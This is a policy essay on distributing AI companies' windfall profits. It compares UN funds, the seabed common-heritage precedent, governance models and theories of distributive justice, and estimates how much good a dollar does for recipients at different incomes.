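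*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes problems with paying people directly and with paying them through their governments. Direct payments let outsiders decide how to allocate resources inside a country, which governments may resent if the sums are large. Payments through governments invite political interference and make it harder to see where the money went.

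### The UN's global fund for AI

The UN's own plan is far smaller than any of these proposals. In 2024 an expert advisory body appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a global fund to help poorer countries get the computing power, data and skills to use AI and build their own. The fund would not give them a share of AI companies' profits.

Member states weakened the recommendation almost at once. In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement they adopted in September 2024, they asked Guterres only to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the idea into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. In July 2025 he published a report on how every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The options included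 charitable money, cheap loans, free computing time and research centres shared by several countries. Guterres then promised to consult governments and possible donors about setting up a fund.

Guterres was still calling for a fund in February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of a single technology company's yearly revenue. The fund is not known to have launched or received any pledges since then.

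Even at its full size, the fund would hold about 36 cents for each person on Earth. Because it would depend on donations, it would not grow with AI profits unless donors chose to give more.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that governments outside the West and China mostly wanted access to AI and a say in its rules at the General Assembly in September 2026. Pakistan supported slowing the most advanced AI but feared that this could become "a new form of gatekeeping". South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, came closest to asking for a share of the gains. He proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which people everywhere would benefit from AI in health care, social security and housing. These are services, and it is unclear who would pay for them.

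Another suggestion is to spend AI wealth on the Sustainable Development Goals, seventeen aims that UN members agreed to reach by 2030, including an end to extreme poverty and hunger. Dennis and colleagues cite figures showing that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty and that only 17% of the goals' targets are on track. Using goals that every member has already accepted would avoid a long negotiation over what the money is for.

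But the goals contain 169 targets, from ending malaria to promoting sustainable tourism, with no order of priority. Almost any project would qualify, so whoever controlled the fund would still have to decide which ones to pay for. The goals also expire in 2030, quite possibly before any company earns a windfall.

### GovAI's options for sharing the benefits

Rich countries could share AI as well as money. Dennis and colleagues consider giving poorer countries the means to develop it, such as chips and data, or cheaper access to finished systems. In early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries, so a subsidy could help a student in Malawi considerably. However, a family that needs food or a doctor would rather have the money, some of which it could still spend on AI. Sharing chips and powerful models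 also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities, a risk that cash raises much less directly.

The paper describes three main ways for public institutions to share the money. Governments could tax AI profits and raise their foreign aid, which needs no new organisation. But in 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's longstanding target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

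AI developers and their home countries could instead pay into a multilateral fund that makes grants. Companies would not each have to design an aid programme. A joint fund might also look more legitimate than separate private ones, though it would still need contributors.

The most ambitious option is an international version of the "AI Growth Bond". A group of governments would buy shares in AI companies and their suppliers, then distribute the dividends around the world. This would work as a kind of insurance, because if AI companies became rich by replacing workers, the shares would pay the most when people had lost their wages.

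If the UN had raised Guterres's $3 billion, it could have bought about 36 million Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83. If the company reached the windfall threshold, each share would earn roughly $75 a year, giving the fund a claim to $2.7 billion annually, nearly as much as it had invested. If Anthropic failed, the fund would lose everything. The purchase price is a larger obstacle than that risk. To earn $100 billion a year from the same windfall, the UN would have needed about $111 billion in November 2026, more than any country gives in foreign aid in a year.

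Dennis and colleagues also consider whether sharing is necessary. AI systems are getting cheaper, and people in most countries can already download good ones for free. That would spread the benefits of using AI, but it would not give a Kenyan any claim on the profits, and an AI windfall exists only if some company keeps its profits high.

They worry more that a powerful country could use the payments to pressure poorer ones, for instance by threatening to cut off any government that bought a rival's AI. It could also offer the payments to governments that accept safety rules, which might make everyone safer. Sending the money through an international body would make the threats harder to carry out, as long as the country supplying the money could not also control the body.

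### The common heritage of the seabed

Governments have tried before to share a future fortune with all of humanity. In November 1967, Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind", according to the United Nations' *Mineral resources*. Parts of the seabed are covered with lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and Pardo wanted everyone to benefit from them.

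The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned his idea into law. No state may claim the seabed beyond national waters, and mining there must benefit humankind as a whole, with particular regard for developing countries. The International Seabed Authority, which is based in Jamaica and has more than 170 members, controls all mining in the area and must share the financial benefits "equitably".

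The convention gives no formula for doing so. The Authority's Council has to agree on the detailed rules by consensus, so any of its 36 members can block them. Those members include large buyers of the metals, countries that have invested in seabed mining, countries that export the same metals from mines on land, and developing countries with other interests. Cheap seabed copper hurts exporters such as Chile and helps buyers such as Japan.

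Countries have argued even longer about royalties, the payments a miner makes for what it extracts. Under the 1982 convention, a company could pay 5% of the value of its metals for the first ten years and 12% after that, or choose a lower charge plus a share of its profits. Industrial countries objected to these and other terms. A 1994 agreement removed the rates and required only that payments be fair and similar to those for mining on land.

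Members are still negotiating what that means. Each seabed miner needs a state to sponsor it, and that state may exempt it from tax. Several countries therefore want an "equalisation measure", which would make effective tax rates similar for seabed miners and miners on land, according to the research institute IISD. If a copper mine in Zambia paid 40% of its profits in taxes and royalties and a seabed miner paid only 15%, the measure would aim to collect the difference of 25 percentage points. In March 2026 the Council was still discussing the measure, the design of the royalties, and whether to take a share when companies sell their mining rights, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 11 March 2026* (2026) reports.

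The Authority has no mining revenue to distribute. No company has mined the deep seabed commercially, and the Authority had approved no contract to do so by early 2026, according to Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against the industry. In the 59 years since Pardo's speech, the common heritage principle has led to meetings, exploration and some training for people from developing countries.

Even the first royalties might not reach the public. The Authority would use early income to cover its own costs and to compensate developing countries whose mines had lost business, according to the news article *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*. In July 2026 the conservation group Oceans North told the Council that mines on land could lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority would take in. If that is right, the Authority could not fully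 cover those losses, let alone pay anyone else.

The members also have not agreed on how to pay out whatever is left. The Authority's Finance Committee is working on a Common Heritage Fund as one alternative to dividing the money directly. Costa Rica complained at the July meeting that other options had not been properly discussed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). In *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a briefing published by Greenpeace, Bombaka and Tippet (2026) doubt that the committee's proposals so far would bring developing countries the material benefits they have a right to expect.

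The delay is partly due to caution about the environment. Forty-six countries want a pause because scientists know little about life on the ocean floor. AI companies are already selling their products, so an AI fund would not have to wait for an industry to begin.

The seabed was an easier case in another way, because nobody owned it in 1967 and Pardo was asking states to give up claims they had not yet made. AI companies' shareholders would be giving up money that the law already treats as theirs. Even so, the United States objected to the seabed rules and never joined the convention. In 2025 the American arm of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, announced that it would apply for a mining permit under US law instead. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that mining without its approval would violate international law. The US government had not approved an application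 by July 2026, but applications under US law already overlapped with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for its own mining arm. A country that can reject shared rules for a seabed it doesn't own can more easily reject them for companies on its own territory.

### The state of the UN's finances

The UN would have to grow enormously to handle a windfall. Its regular budget, which pays for its headquarters, diplomacy and human rights work, is $3.45 billion for 2026, $270 million less than the year before, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The UN secretariat has cut 3,116 posts, and Secretary-General Guterres has proposed another 1.2% budget cut for 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). The whole UN system, including agencies that feed refugees and vaccinate children,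 had an income of $68.3 billion in 2024. Under the Windfall Clause, a single company with profits of 2% of world output would owe $267.5 billion a year, nearly four times the whole system's 2024 income.

Almost half of the regular budget comes from three countries, by the shares listed in the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026).

| Member | Share of the regular budget | Share of peacekeeping costs | Votes in the General Assembly |
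|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 26% | 1 |
| China | 20% | 24% | 1 |
| Japan | 7% | 7% | 1 |
| The other 190 members | 51% | 43% | 190 |

When one of the largest contributors doesn't pay, the UN runs short of cash. In October 2026, members owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping, according to *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (Bhardwaj, 2026). At the end of September, the United States alone owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, roughly 90% and 70% of those totals. The US government had told Congress in August that it planned to pay $725 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. China does pay, but in 2024 it didn't finish paying until 27 December.

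An old rule made the shortage worse. If members owed $100 and paid only $80, the UN could spend no more than $80, and then had to credit the "unspent" $20 to its members, including those that had never paid. Members suspended this rule in June 2026 for a four-year trial. Without the suspension, the UN would have had to give up $420 million from its regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said at the time that the regular budget did not have enough cash to last beyond August unless more dues arrived.

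Nearly three-quarters of the UN's income comes from voluntary contributions, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). Donors increasingly decide what this money is for. If a government gives a UN agency $50 million for flood relief in Pakistan, the agency cannot use it for a famine in Sudan.

AI profits could free the UN from this dependence. An endowment of about $86 billion that paid out 4% a year would cover the regular budget permanently, and one very large windfall under the Clause would provide three times that much in its first year. The UN could then investigate abuses in China or the United States without risking its ability to pay its staff.

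A UN with its own fortune would also be harder to reform, because it could ignore outside demands, good or bad, and the people it serves cannot vote its leaders out. The Trump administration says it has withheld money because the UN is inefficient, corrupt and hostile to the United States and Israel. Whether or not those charges are fair, the pressure contributed to a programme of cuts that UN leaders might otherwise have avoided.

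### Who would decide how to spend it

International bodies differ widely in who controls their money. Two of the bodies below are part of the core UN. Among the others, the World Bank lends to governments, mostly in developing countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria makes grants.

| Body | Who votes | What a decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | 193 states, one vote each | Two-thirds for the budget |
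| Security Council | 15 states | Nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain |
| World Bank | Member states, mainly in proportion to their shares | Usually a simple majority |
| Global Fund | Ten seats for donors and ten for recipients and civil society | Two-thirds of each group |

Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so people in small countries have far more voting power per person than people in large ones. The 129 least populous members make up two-thirds of the Assembly but have less than a tenth of the world's population. In principle, they could pass a budget against the wishes of everyone else. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people and about 1% of the votes. At present, the large contributors can protect themselves by refusing to pay, so members usually settle the budget by consensus. The large contributors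 would lose that protection if the money came from an endowment.

The Security Council could easily become deadlocked over a windfall, because the United States and China, which host the leading AI companies, could each veto any payment they disliked. The Council has no role in approving the UN budget today, and there is no good reason to give it a say over windfall payments.

The World Bank links votes to members' financial contributions. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, enough to block changes to the Bank's basic rules by itself. This reassures the largest contributor, which is useful if its consent is needed. Weighted voting suits a body that distributes its members' own money better than one that holds money for all of humanity. India has about 3% of the votes at the Bank, compared with 0.5% in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote.

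Weighting votes by population would give India a share of the votes that matches its share of the world's people, but its government would still cast them. A Uyghur in western China would hardly feel better represented if China's government had 17% of the votes instead of 0.5%.

Governments already use their influence over the UN's budget for their own purposes. A committee of 21 supposedly independent experts reviews each budget, but diplomats told Human Rights Watch that the Chinese and Russian experts essentially follow their governments. Those two governments have led attempts to cut human rights posts, and the United States and Israel have supported an unsuccessful effort to stop funding an inquiry into abuses in Israel and Palestine. Human rights work accounts for less than 1% of the UN system's income. Governments would have much more reason to interfere if hundreds of billions of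 dollars were available.

The UN has few ways to punish a large member that breaks its rules. A country loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears reach two full years of dues, but it can avoid this with a small payment. A permanent member keeps its seat and veto on the Security Council however much it owes. Smaller UN bodies have sometimes punished late payment more firmly. The International Labour Organization, for example, cancelled an American's appointment as its deputy head because the United States was late with its dues.

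Individuals have even less power than governments. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed a lawsuit by victims because the UN has legal immunity. Immunity protects the UN from hostile governments and their judges, but it would also leave people with no court to turn to if the UN held their shares of the windfall in trust and refused to hand them over. Saddam Hussein's government also took kickbacks through the Oil-for-Food programme under UN supervision, which gives critics another reason to distrust the UN with large sums.

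### A new fund with a single purpose

Supporters of an international recipient can accept most of these criticisms and propose a new body instead. Dennis and colleagues suggest learning from the Global Fund, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which all have narrow aims and receive money from governments and private donors.

The Global Fund avoids several of the UN's problems. Its board gives votes to governments, charities and people living with the diseases it fights. Neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other group, because a decision needs two-thirds of each. When all ten members of a group are present, four can block a decision, but no single government can. Outsiders can check whether the fund is achieving its aim by counting how many people receive treatment and how many die. The fund can also suspend payments to a government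 that misuses its grants, as it did in Uganda in 2005.

An AI fund could copy this arrangement. Half of the board might represent the companies and countries that supply the money, and the other half the people meant to benefit from it. Recipients such as the woman in Haiti could have a right to take complaints against the fund to an independent tribunal.

A narrow purpose is not enough, since the Seabed Authority has one too. The Global Fund started with willing donors and approved its first grants in 2002, the year it opened, while the Authority can't collect anything until countries with opposing interests agree. An AI fund would probably do better to start with a few willing countries and companies and let others join later, even though it would then represent less of the world.

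Donors who are willing at the start can later stop giving. The United States has provided about a third of the Global Fund's money, so a single US election can seriously damage the fund. A fund that owned shares in AI companies would be safer because it would receive dividends without asking for new pledges each year.

Size is a harder problem. The Global Fund distributes roughly $5 billion a year. Even if it could use several times as much, a windfall contribution of $267.5 billion would be far more than one campaign against three diseases could spend well. The money would have to be divided among many funds, perhaps including others for schools, clean energy and pandemic defence, and somebody would have to decide how much each received. Governments would then have the same argument they have at the UN, with more at stake.

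The founders could prevent some of this by fixing the division in advance. They might reserve 10% for epidemics and other shared dangers and require the fund to pay the rest to individuals, which would leave the board much less to fight over. But if the windfall were $5 billion, the reserve would get $500 million and each person would get about 54 cents, so the rule would also need a minimum below which the fund made no individual payments.

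## Which boundary around the recipients is arbitrary

The usual reasons for a fund to pay some people and not others are that the recipients acquired the money fairly, helped to create it, belong to the same state, lost something to AI, or need it most. Each reason selects a different group, and often not the group its supporters want to pay.

### Fair acquisition

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of unequal fortunes. He argued that people may keep whatever they acquire without wronging anyone, and anything its owners freely sell or give them, so any distribution that arises in these ways is just. On this principle an AI company's profits belong to its shareholders, wherever they live, so a Singaporean with one share has a claim that an American with none lacks.

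This argument is weakest on first acquisition, because somebody has to acquire a thing before anyone can trade it. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, adapts a condition from John Locke that taking an unowned thing creates no permanent property right if it leaves people who can no longer use the thing worse off, unless the taker compensates them. Under this condition, someone who claims the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes for the water, but a medical researcher can set any price for a new drug made from common chemicals, because everyone else can still get the chemicals.

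A company that trains a model on an encyclopedia also leaves the encyclopedia there for others to use. But Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares AI companies to the landowners who fenced off England's common land between about 1600 and 1800, depriving villagers of grazing and firewood. Williams argues that the companies turn shared knowledge into private wealth, while large amounts of poor AI-generated text wear down the communities that maintain that knowledge. If an encyclopedia's volunteer editors quit because they spent every evening deleting such text, readers would lose something they used to have, and Locke's condition would apply. The companies would then owe compensation for the damage, which might be much less than their profits.

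Companies also trained on books that did have owners. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books, roughly 0.1% of its value when it listed. If a company wrongly copied books for its first model, it is hard to say how far that undermines its claim to the profit from its tenth. *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* (Mack, 2022) reports that Nozick once said he would like an account of the "half-lives" of historical injustices, which would help answer this question.

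Mack also mentions the philosopher Hillel Steiner's point that Nozick's arguments count against repeatedly correcting a distribution, but not against dividing unowned things once at the start. A follower of Nozick could therefore accept the equal claims to space in *AI 2040* and still reject a yearly tax on Anthropic.

### The collective knowledge of humanity

Contribution looks like a better reason to pay people who own no shares. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, and in his bill, that wealth built on humanity's collective knowledge must benefit humanity. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders states the premise this argument leaves out, that the public should share in any wealth that a public resource generates. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that the work of millions of people went into AI, down to every tweet.

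Sanders hopes to pay Americans $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 each. If that money were shared among all of humanity instead, each American would receive about $42. To justify keeping it at home, Sanders would also have to argue that each country may keep whatever AI wealth it can obtain, which a Kenyan teacher whose lesson notes helped to train the same model has no reason to accept.

He also says that the companies have essentially stolen the work of writers, artists and others. That is a separate argument, and it leads to a different conclusion, that the companies owe money to the people whose work they took. Those people could include a novelist in Nairobi, but not a retired American who never published anything.

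Public research funding is a somewhat better reason to draw the boundary at national borders. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning point out that American agencies such as the National Science Foundation funded much of the basic research behind AI. They suggest that companies could contribute shares according to how much they use publicly funded research and infrastructure. That might justify paying the retired bus driver in Detroit and not the one across the river in Windsor. But Canadian public money supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks in Toronto, so the driver in Windsor has a similar claim. Both governments also let anyone use the results without asking for a return, so shareholders could fairly object that taxpayers, too, are changing the terms after the research has proved profitable.

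The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made a much broader argument in *A Basic Income for All*. People in rich countries earn far more than people in poor ones, and not because they try harder. Simon thought the main cause was "social capital", chiefly stored knowledge and skill in organising and governing, and that it produced about 90% of income in rich societies. He regarded this capital as belonging jointly to society, so in his view a 90% income tax would return the money to its real owners. By his figures, a 70% tax would have paid for every American government programme and left about $8,000 a year for each inhabitant. Earners would have kept 30% of their income, three times the share he guessed they had earned themselves.

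*The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance* (Alperovitz and Daly, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. It cites the economist Robert Solow, who attributed nearly 90% of American productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 to technical change in the broadest sense. People today work no harder than their great-grandparents did but produce far more because they know more. Alperovitz and Daly call this knowledge an unearned gift from the past and ask why it doesn't benefit everyone in society more equally.

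Simon limited his argument to the United States and expressly set aside justice between nations. Yet he compared nations to make his case and saw no moral basis for an inalienable right to inherit resources. Most Americans got their citizenship at birth, so it is hard to see why his reasoning should stop at the border.

There is also no clear reason to limit a claim based on shared knowledge to AI, since mobile phones, vaccines and supermarkets depend on shared knowledge too. Simon accepted this and would have taxed all income, but anyone who wants to claim only AI profits has to explain what makes them different.

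In *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, Sternberg (2010) denies that shared knowledge justifies any redistribution. One reason for doubt is that shared knowledge can't explain why one person earns more than another. If two bakers use the same ancient recipe and one sells more bread because she gets up earlier, the recipe accounts for nearly all of the bread but not for the difference in their sales. She has a good claim to her extra sales, but that doesn't settle who should benefit from what the recipe makes possible for both of them.

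AI companies do use other people's work more directly than a baker does. Williams cites a study which found that training text would be the largest cost of a major model if companies had to pay for it. In practice the people who supply data get almost nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to how little one person's data adds when a company already has everyone else's. Contributors have a much stronger claim together than separately, because a company could build its model without any one person's writing but not without everyone's. But there would be no model without chips or electricity either, and the suppliers of text, chips and electricity can't each claim the entire profit.

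AI is unusual in that it can replace people with the help of their own past work. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) objects to this in the case of translators, whose clients paid for each finished text but not for its later use in training. That is a good reason to pay translators, but they are a small minority in every country, so it doesn't support a national dividend or an equal payment to everyone on Earth.

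Shared knowledge may also be a better reason to share the technology than to share the profits. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) compares AI to a public library. Patents and copyrights expire so that everyone can eventually use what inventors and writers have made, and by analogy people who can't afford AI should still have access to it. The popular argument therefore supports a global fund better than a national one, but it supports cheap access to AI better than either, since a library lends books to its readers and doesn't pay them.

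### Birthplace and fellow citizens

A national dividend needs some other justification, and the most developed justifications concern the state. They began as replies to critics of John Rawls, the American political philosopher. Rawls argued that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members, partly because nobody deserves to be born into a rich family. He did not apply this rule to the world.

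The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains that Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge thought John Rawls should have applied his principles of justice to the whole world. They argued that people's prospects shouldn't depend on things they can't control, such as where they are born, so inequality between Americans and Kenyans needs the same justification as inequality between rich and poor Americans. Beitz added that world trade already joins people in one scheme of cooperation, so what people owe each other doesn't stop at borders. Joseph Carens compared citizenship of a rich country to feudal privilege, which people also got at birth and kept for life. By this reasoning, a dividend only for Americans would be somewhat arbitrary, because most Americans are citizens by birth.

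Brian Barry replied that trade is not enough to create such duties. Prehistoric people exchanged pottery and weapons with strangers without forming a single society with them. This answers Beitz's point about cooperation but not the complaint about luck, because a Kenyan's birthplace would be just as arbitrary if Kenya traded with nobody.

In a sentence that Mises Review quotes, Thomas Nagel grants that birth in a poor country is as arbitrary as birth in a poor family, but he denies that justice requires equality between countries. Citizens have a "dual role", according to the passages in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), because they must obey their society's rules and the state makes those rules in their name. The driver in Detroit can therefore ask why he should accept tax laws that let a few shareholders keep a windfall, while the driver in Windsor can't, because nobody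 asks him to accept American law. Nagel thinks that people everywhere should be safe from starvation and murder, but he considers this a humanitarian duty that doesn't imply equal shares.

Michael Blake relies more on freedom. In *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* he presents his view as impartial, since every state has the same duties to its own people. His argument can be set out in four steps:

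1. A state that forces people to obey its laws limits their control over their own lives, so it must justify this to them.
2. It can't simply stop, because nobody could plan a life without settled laws.
3. An adequate justification must include concern for how much the people under its laws have compared with one another.
4. A state coerces its own people in this way, but not foreigners.

If all four are right, the United States must care about how AI profits are shared among Americans, but not about the gap between Americans and Kenyans. The people with a claim would be those who live under American law, who aren't exactly the same group as citizens. A Filipino nurse who has worked in Chicago for ten years would have a claim, while an American who has lived in Paris since childhood would have a weaker one, because he is mostly under French law.

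Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, objects that states regularly coerce foreigners too, by keeping them out. The effect can be serious, since some people sell everything they own and risk their lives to cross a border. Blake answers that this is a different kind of coercion and needs a different justification. If the difference is that a state rules its own people through law, or in their name, Abizadeh thinks the result is perverse, because a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by using plain force and not pretending to represent anyone. Abizadeh adds that even if coercion creates a duty to care about equality, something else might create one too.

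Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel add that countries can't realistically refuse the rules of the World Trade Organization. Those rules oblige members to protect foreign copyrights and patents, so a Philippine court may have to enforce an American AI company's property rights against Filipinos. These objections show that foreigners are owed some justification, but not that their claim to one is as strong as that of people whom the state also taxes, polices and imprisons.

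David Miller appeals to shared nationality instead of force. He argues that national ties matter morally, and that the right way to share within a nation may not be right for the world. His view is compatible with birthplace being a matter of luck. Parents have special duties to their own children, even though children don't choose their parents either.

Special duties can guide how Americans divide what belongs to America, but they can't settle whether the AI windfall belongs to it. Parents' duty to feed their children doesn't entitle them to take food from a neighbour's fridge. Samuel Freeman's partial answer is that property, contracts and companies exist only because a country's legal system creates and enforces them. If so, Americans could claim a say over an American company's profits because their laws made the company possible. That argument works well for the company's American sales,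 but its sales in Manila depend on Philippine law as well.

### Lost work and imposed risk

People who harm others without their consent should normally compensate them. If AI companies take away some people's work and put everyone in danger, they owe those people compensation, whatever their nationality.

Nozick would reject the part about work. In his theory, someone who starts selling the same product as another person does no wrong by taking the customers. Digital cameras ruined much of the film business, and few people thought the camera makers should compensate it. The French socialist Charles Fourier believed that society owed everyone a minimum income because civilisation had taken away their freedom to hunt and gather. Nozick replied that only people who had lost more from civilisation than they gained could claim anything. By the same reasoning, a clerk who lost her job to AI but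 survived cancer thanks to an AI-designed drug might be owed nothing.

Governments can avoid this dispute by making compensation part of a bargain, so that nobody has to prove a company did anything wrong. In Huang and Manning's example, a trucking company contributes shares in return for permission to run driverless lorries, and some of those shares go to the drivers it replaces.

Compensation for lost work would preserve existing inequalities. A lawyer who lost a salary of $200,000 would receive 40 times as much as a clerk who lost $5,000, and a subsistence farmer who never had a salary would receive nothing.

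Compensation for risk would reach many more people. Suppose that AI gave each person a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and that the right compensation for a death was $1 million. Each person could claim $100 a year. For 8.3 billion people that comes to $830 billion, about two-thirds of a company's profit at the windfall threshold. Compensation for risk is probably the best argument for an equal global payment, since it includes everyone. But nobody knows the true probability, and people who receive $100 haven't necessarily agreed to the risk. If the danger were that great, they might reasonably prefer the companies to reduce it.

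### Need

If some people lack the basics of life and others can provide them without giving up much, the others should do so. Rawls defended a limited duty of this kind between countries, in which well-run societies must help "burdened" societies only until the burdened ones can run decent institutions of their own. He expected much of the help to be know-how rather than money.

Because such a duty has an end point, it can't determine how to divide a whole windfall. If 700 million people in extreme poverty each needed another dollar a day, meeting that need would cost about $256 billion a year, or a fifth of a company's profit at the threshold. Some other principle would have to settle who gets the remaining four-fifths. Need also doesn't explain why AI companies in particular should pay, because a hungry family has the same claim on an oil fortune.

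Nozick argues that a right to life is not a right to whatever one needs to live, since those things may belong to someone else. But he would not let the owner of the only island in an area order a shipwrecked sailor off it. This exception covers only people whom someone's property leaves worse off than they would be if nobody owned it. Most poor people were poor before any AI company existed, so their poverty alone does not qualify them.

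### A call centre in Manila

Suppose an American company sells an AI system that answers customers' phone calls. The company trained it on text from all over the world and on recordings of calls, including many from Manila. A Gulf state's investment fund owns 20% of the company. The company makes $100 billion a year after tax, and 500,000 Filipinos who each earned $6,000 a year have lost their jobs to the system.

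| Reason for paying | Who would be paid | Laid-off worker in Manila | Gulf fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair acquisition | Shareholders | Nothing, unless the company wrongly took the recordings | $20 billion |
| Contribution | Investors, researchers, writers and recorded workers | Something for her recorded calls | Something for its capital |
| Shared state | People in the United States, about $290 each | Nothing | Nothing |
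| Lost work | The 500,000 workers | $6,000 | Nothing |
| Imposed risk | Everyone on Earth, about $12 each | $12 | Nothing |
| Need | The poorest people anywhere | Something only if she is now very poor | Nothing |

The Gulf fund bought its shares with oil money, so on Nozick's principle its claim to them depends on whether the state acquired the oil fairly. If a ruler took the oil from the people who lived there, the shares may belong partly to those people.

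On Nagel and Blake's view, the worker should take her complaint about inequality to the Philippine government, because it governs her and owes her the same concern that the American government owes people in Detroit. But the Philippine government can tax little of the company's profit.

Her claim to compensation is stronger than an ordinary competitor's, because the company used recordings of her own work to replace her. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a company may build artificial voices from recordings it gathered through an unrelated product, and the people who spoke get none of the profit. The workers in Manila probably knew that the call centre recorded calls for training, but they would have assumed this meant training people.

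Compensation would also be cheap. The 500,000 workers together lost $3 billion a year, or 3% of the profit, and their losses would shrink as they found other jobs. If the company covered their losses in full, the Gulf fund's share would fall only from $20 billion to $19.4 billion.

The remaining $97 billion is much harder to divide. Splitting it equally among Americans would give each about $285 but leave nothing for the shareholders or for a farmer in Burundi, who has no shares, wrote none of the training text and never had a call-centre job to lose. She has a claim only because she is poor and an AI accident could harm her too.

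## How much good the same sum does in each group's hands

A farmer in Burundi has a weak claim to an AI company's profits under most of the usual principles, but she might gain more from a payment than people with stronger claims. If she lives on $500 a year, $285 would raise her income by 57%. The same payment would raise the income of an American with $30,000 a year by about 1%.

The good a dollar does is roughly the fraction of it that arrives, multiplied by the marginal value of money to the person who gets it. Suppose a dollar is worth ten times as much to a Bolivian weaver as to a typical American, but only 70 cents of every dollar sent reach her. Sending her a dollar then does 0.7 × 10 = 7 times as much good as giving the American a full dollar.

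### What a dollar is worth at different incomes

Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so someone with twice the income gets half as much good from it. On this assumption, a 1% rise in income does everyone the same amount of good, whether it is $10 for someone living on $1,000 a year or $300 for someone living on $30,000. Surveys of life satisfaction roughly fit this pattern, although a score out of ten is a crude measure of how well someone's life is going.

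A typical American has roughly $30,000 a year to spend when each household's after-tax income is divided among its members, including children. Someone just below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day has about $1,000 a year. A dollar is therefore worth about 30 times as much to the poorer person.

These comparisons may understate the benefits of sending money abroad, because they ignore how much more a dollar buys in poorer countries. The World Bank adjusts incomes for local prices, so $3 a day means what $3 would buy in the United States. A dollar changed into Burundian francs usually buys two or three times as much as a dollar spent in the United States.

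The difference would be smaller if the value of money fell more slowly as people got richer. If it were inversely proportional to the square root of income, a dollar would be worth only about 5.5 times as much to the poorer person. The British Treasury, in its guidance on public spending, instead assumes that the value falls somewhat faster than income rises, which would put the ratio well above 30.

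### $350 billion divided four ways

Senator Sanders's fund would pay out $350 billion a year if it reached the size he expects. The table divides that sum among the four candidates, with the poorest tenth of the world added for comparison.

| Recipient | Yearly payment | Good done by each dollar that arrives (typical American = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Current shareholders | About $56,000 each for the richest 1% of Americans, $480 on average for the rest | About 0.25 |
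| Everyone in the United States | About $1,030 each | 1 |
| Everyone on Earth | About $42 each | About 9 |
| The United Nations | 101 times its regular budget | Anything from below 1 to above 30 |
| The poorest 800 million people | About $440 each | About 25 |

The first row assumes that Americans own all the AI shares, in the same proportions as they own other shares, so the richest 1% get 54% of the money. It also assumes that those people have incomes of $500,000 a year and the other shareholders $60,000. These are guesses. The result would also be different if the shareholders gave the money away. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and if they gave a dollar to a family in Kenya, the good it did would depend on the family's income. Shareholders could also reinvest their gains in something that helps everyone, such as a new vaccine, which is probably their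 best argument against the comparison.

An equal payment to Americans does somewhat more good than the table suggests, because some Americans are poor. A dollar is worth three times as much to someone with $10,000 a year as to someone with $30,000. AI could make many more Americans poor. If a translator in Ohio lost her job and had only $5,000 a year left, a dollar would be worth six times as much to her as to a typical American today. It would still be worth five times as much to someone living on $1,000 as to her.

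The figure for everyone on Earth assumes a simplified world where a tenth of people live on $1,000 a year, four-tenths on $2,500, four-tenths on $8,000 and a tenth on $30,000. A dollar is worth 30, 12, 3.75 and 1 to these groups respectively, an average of about 9. Most of the benefit goes to the poorer half, and the $42 that each American receives does almost no good.

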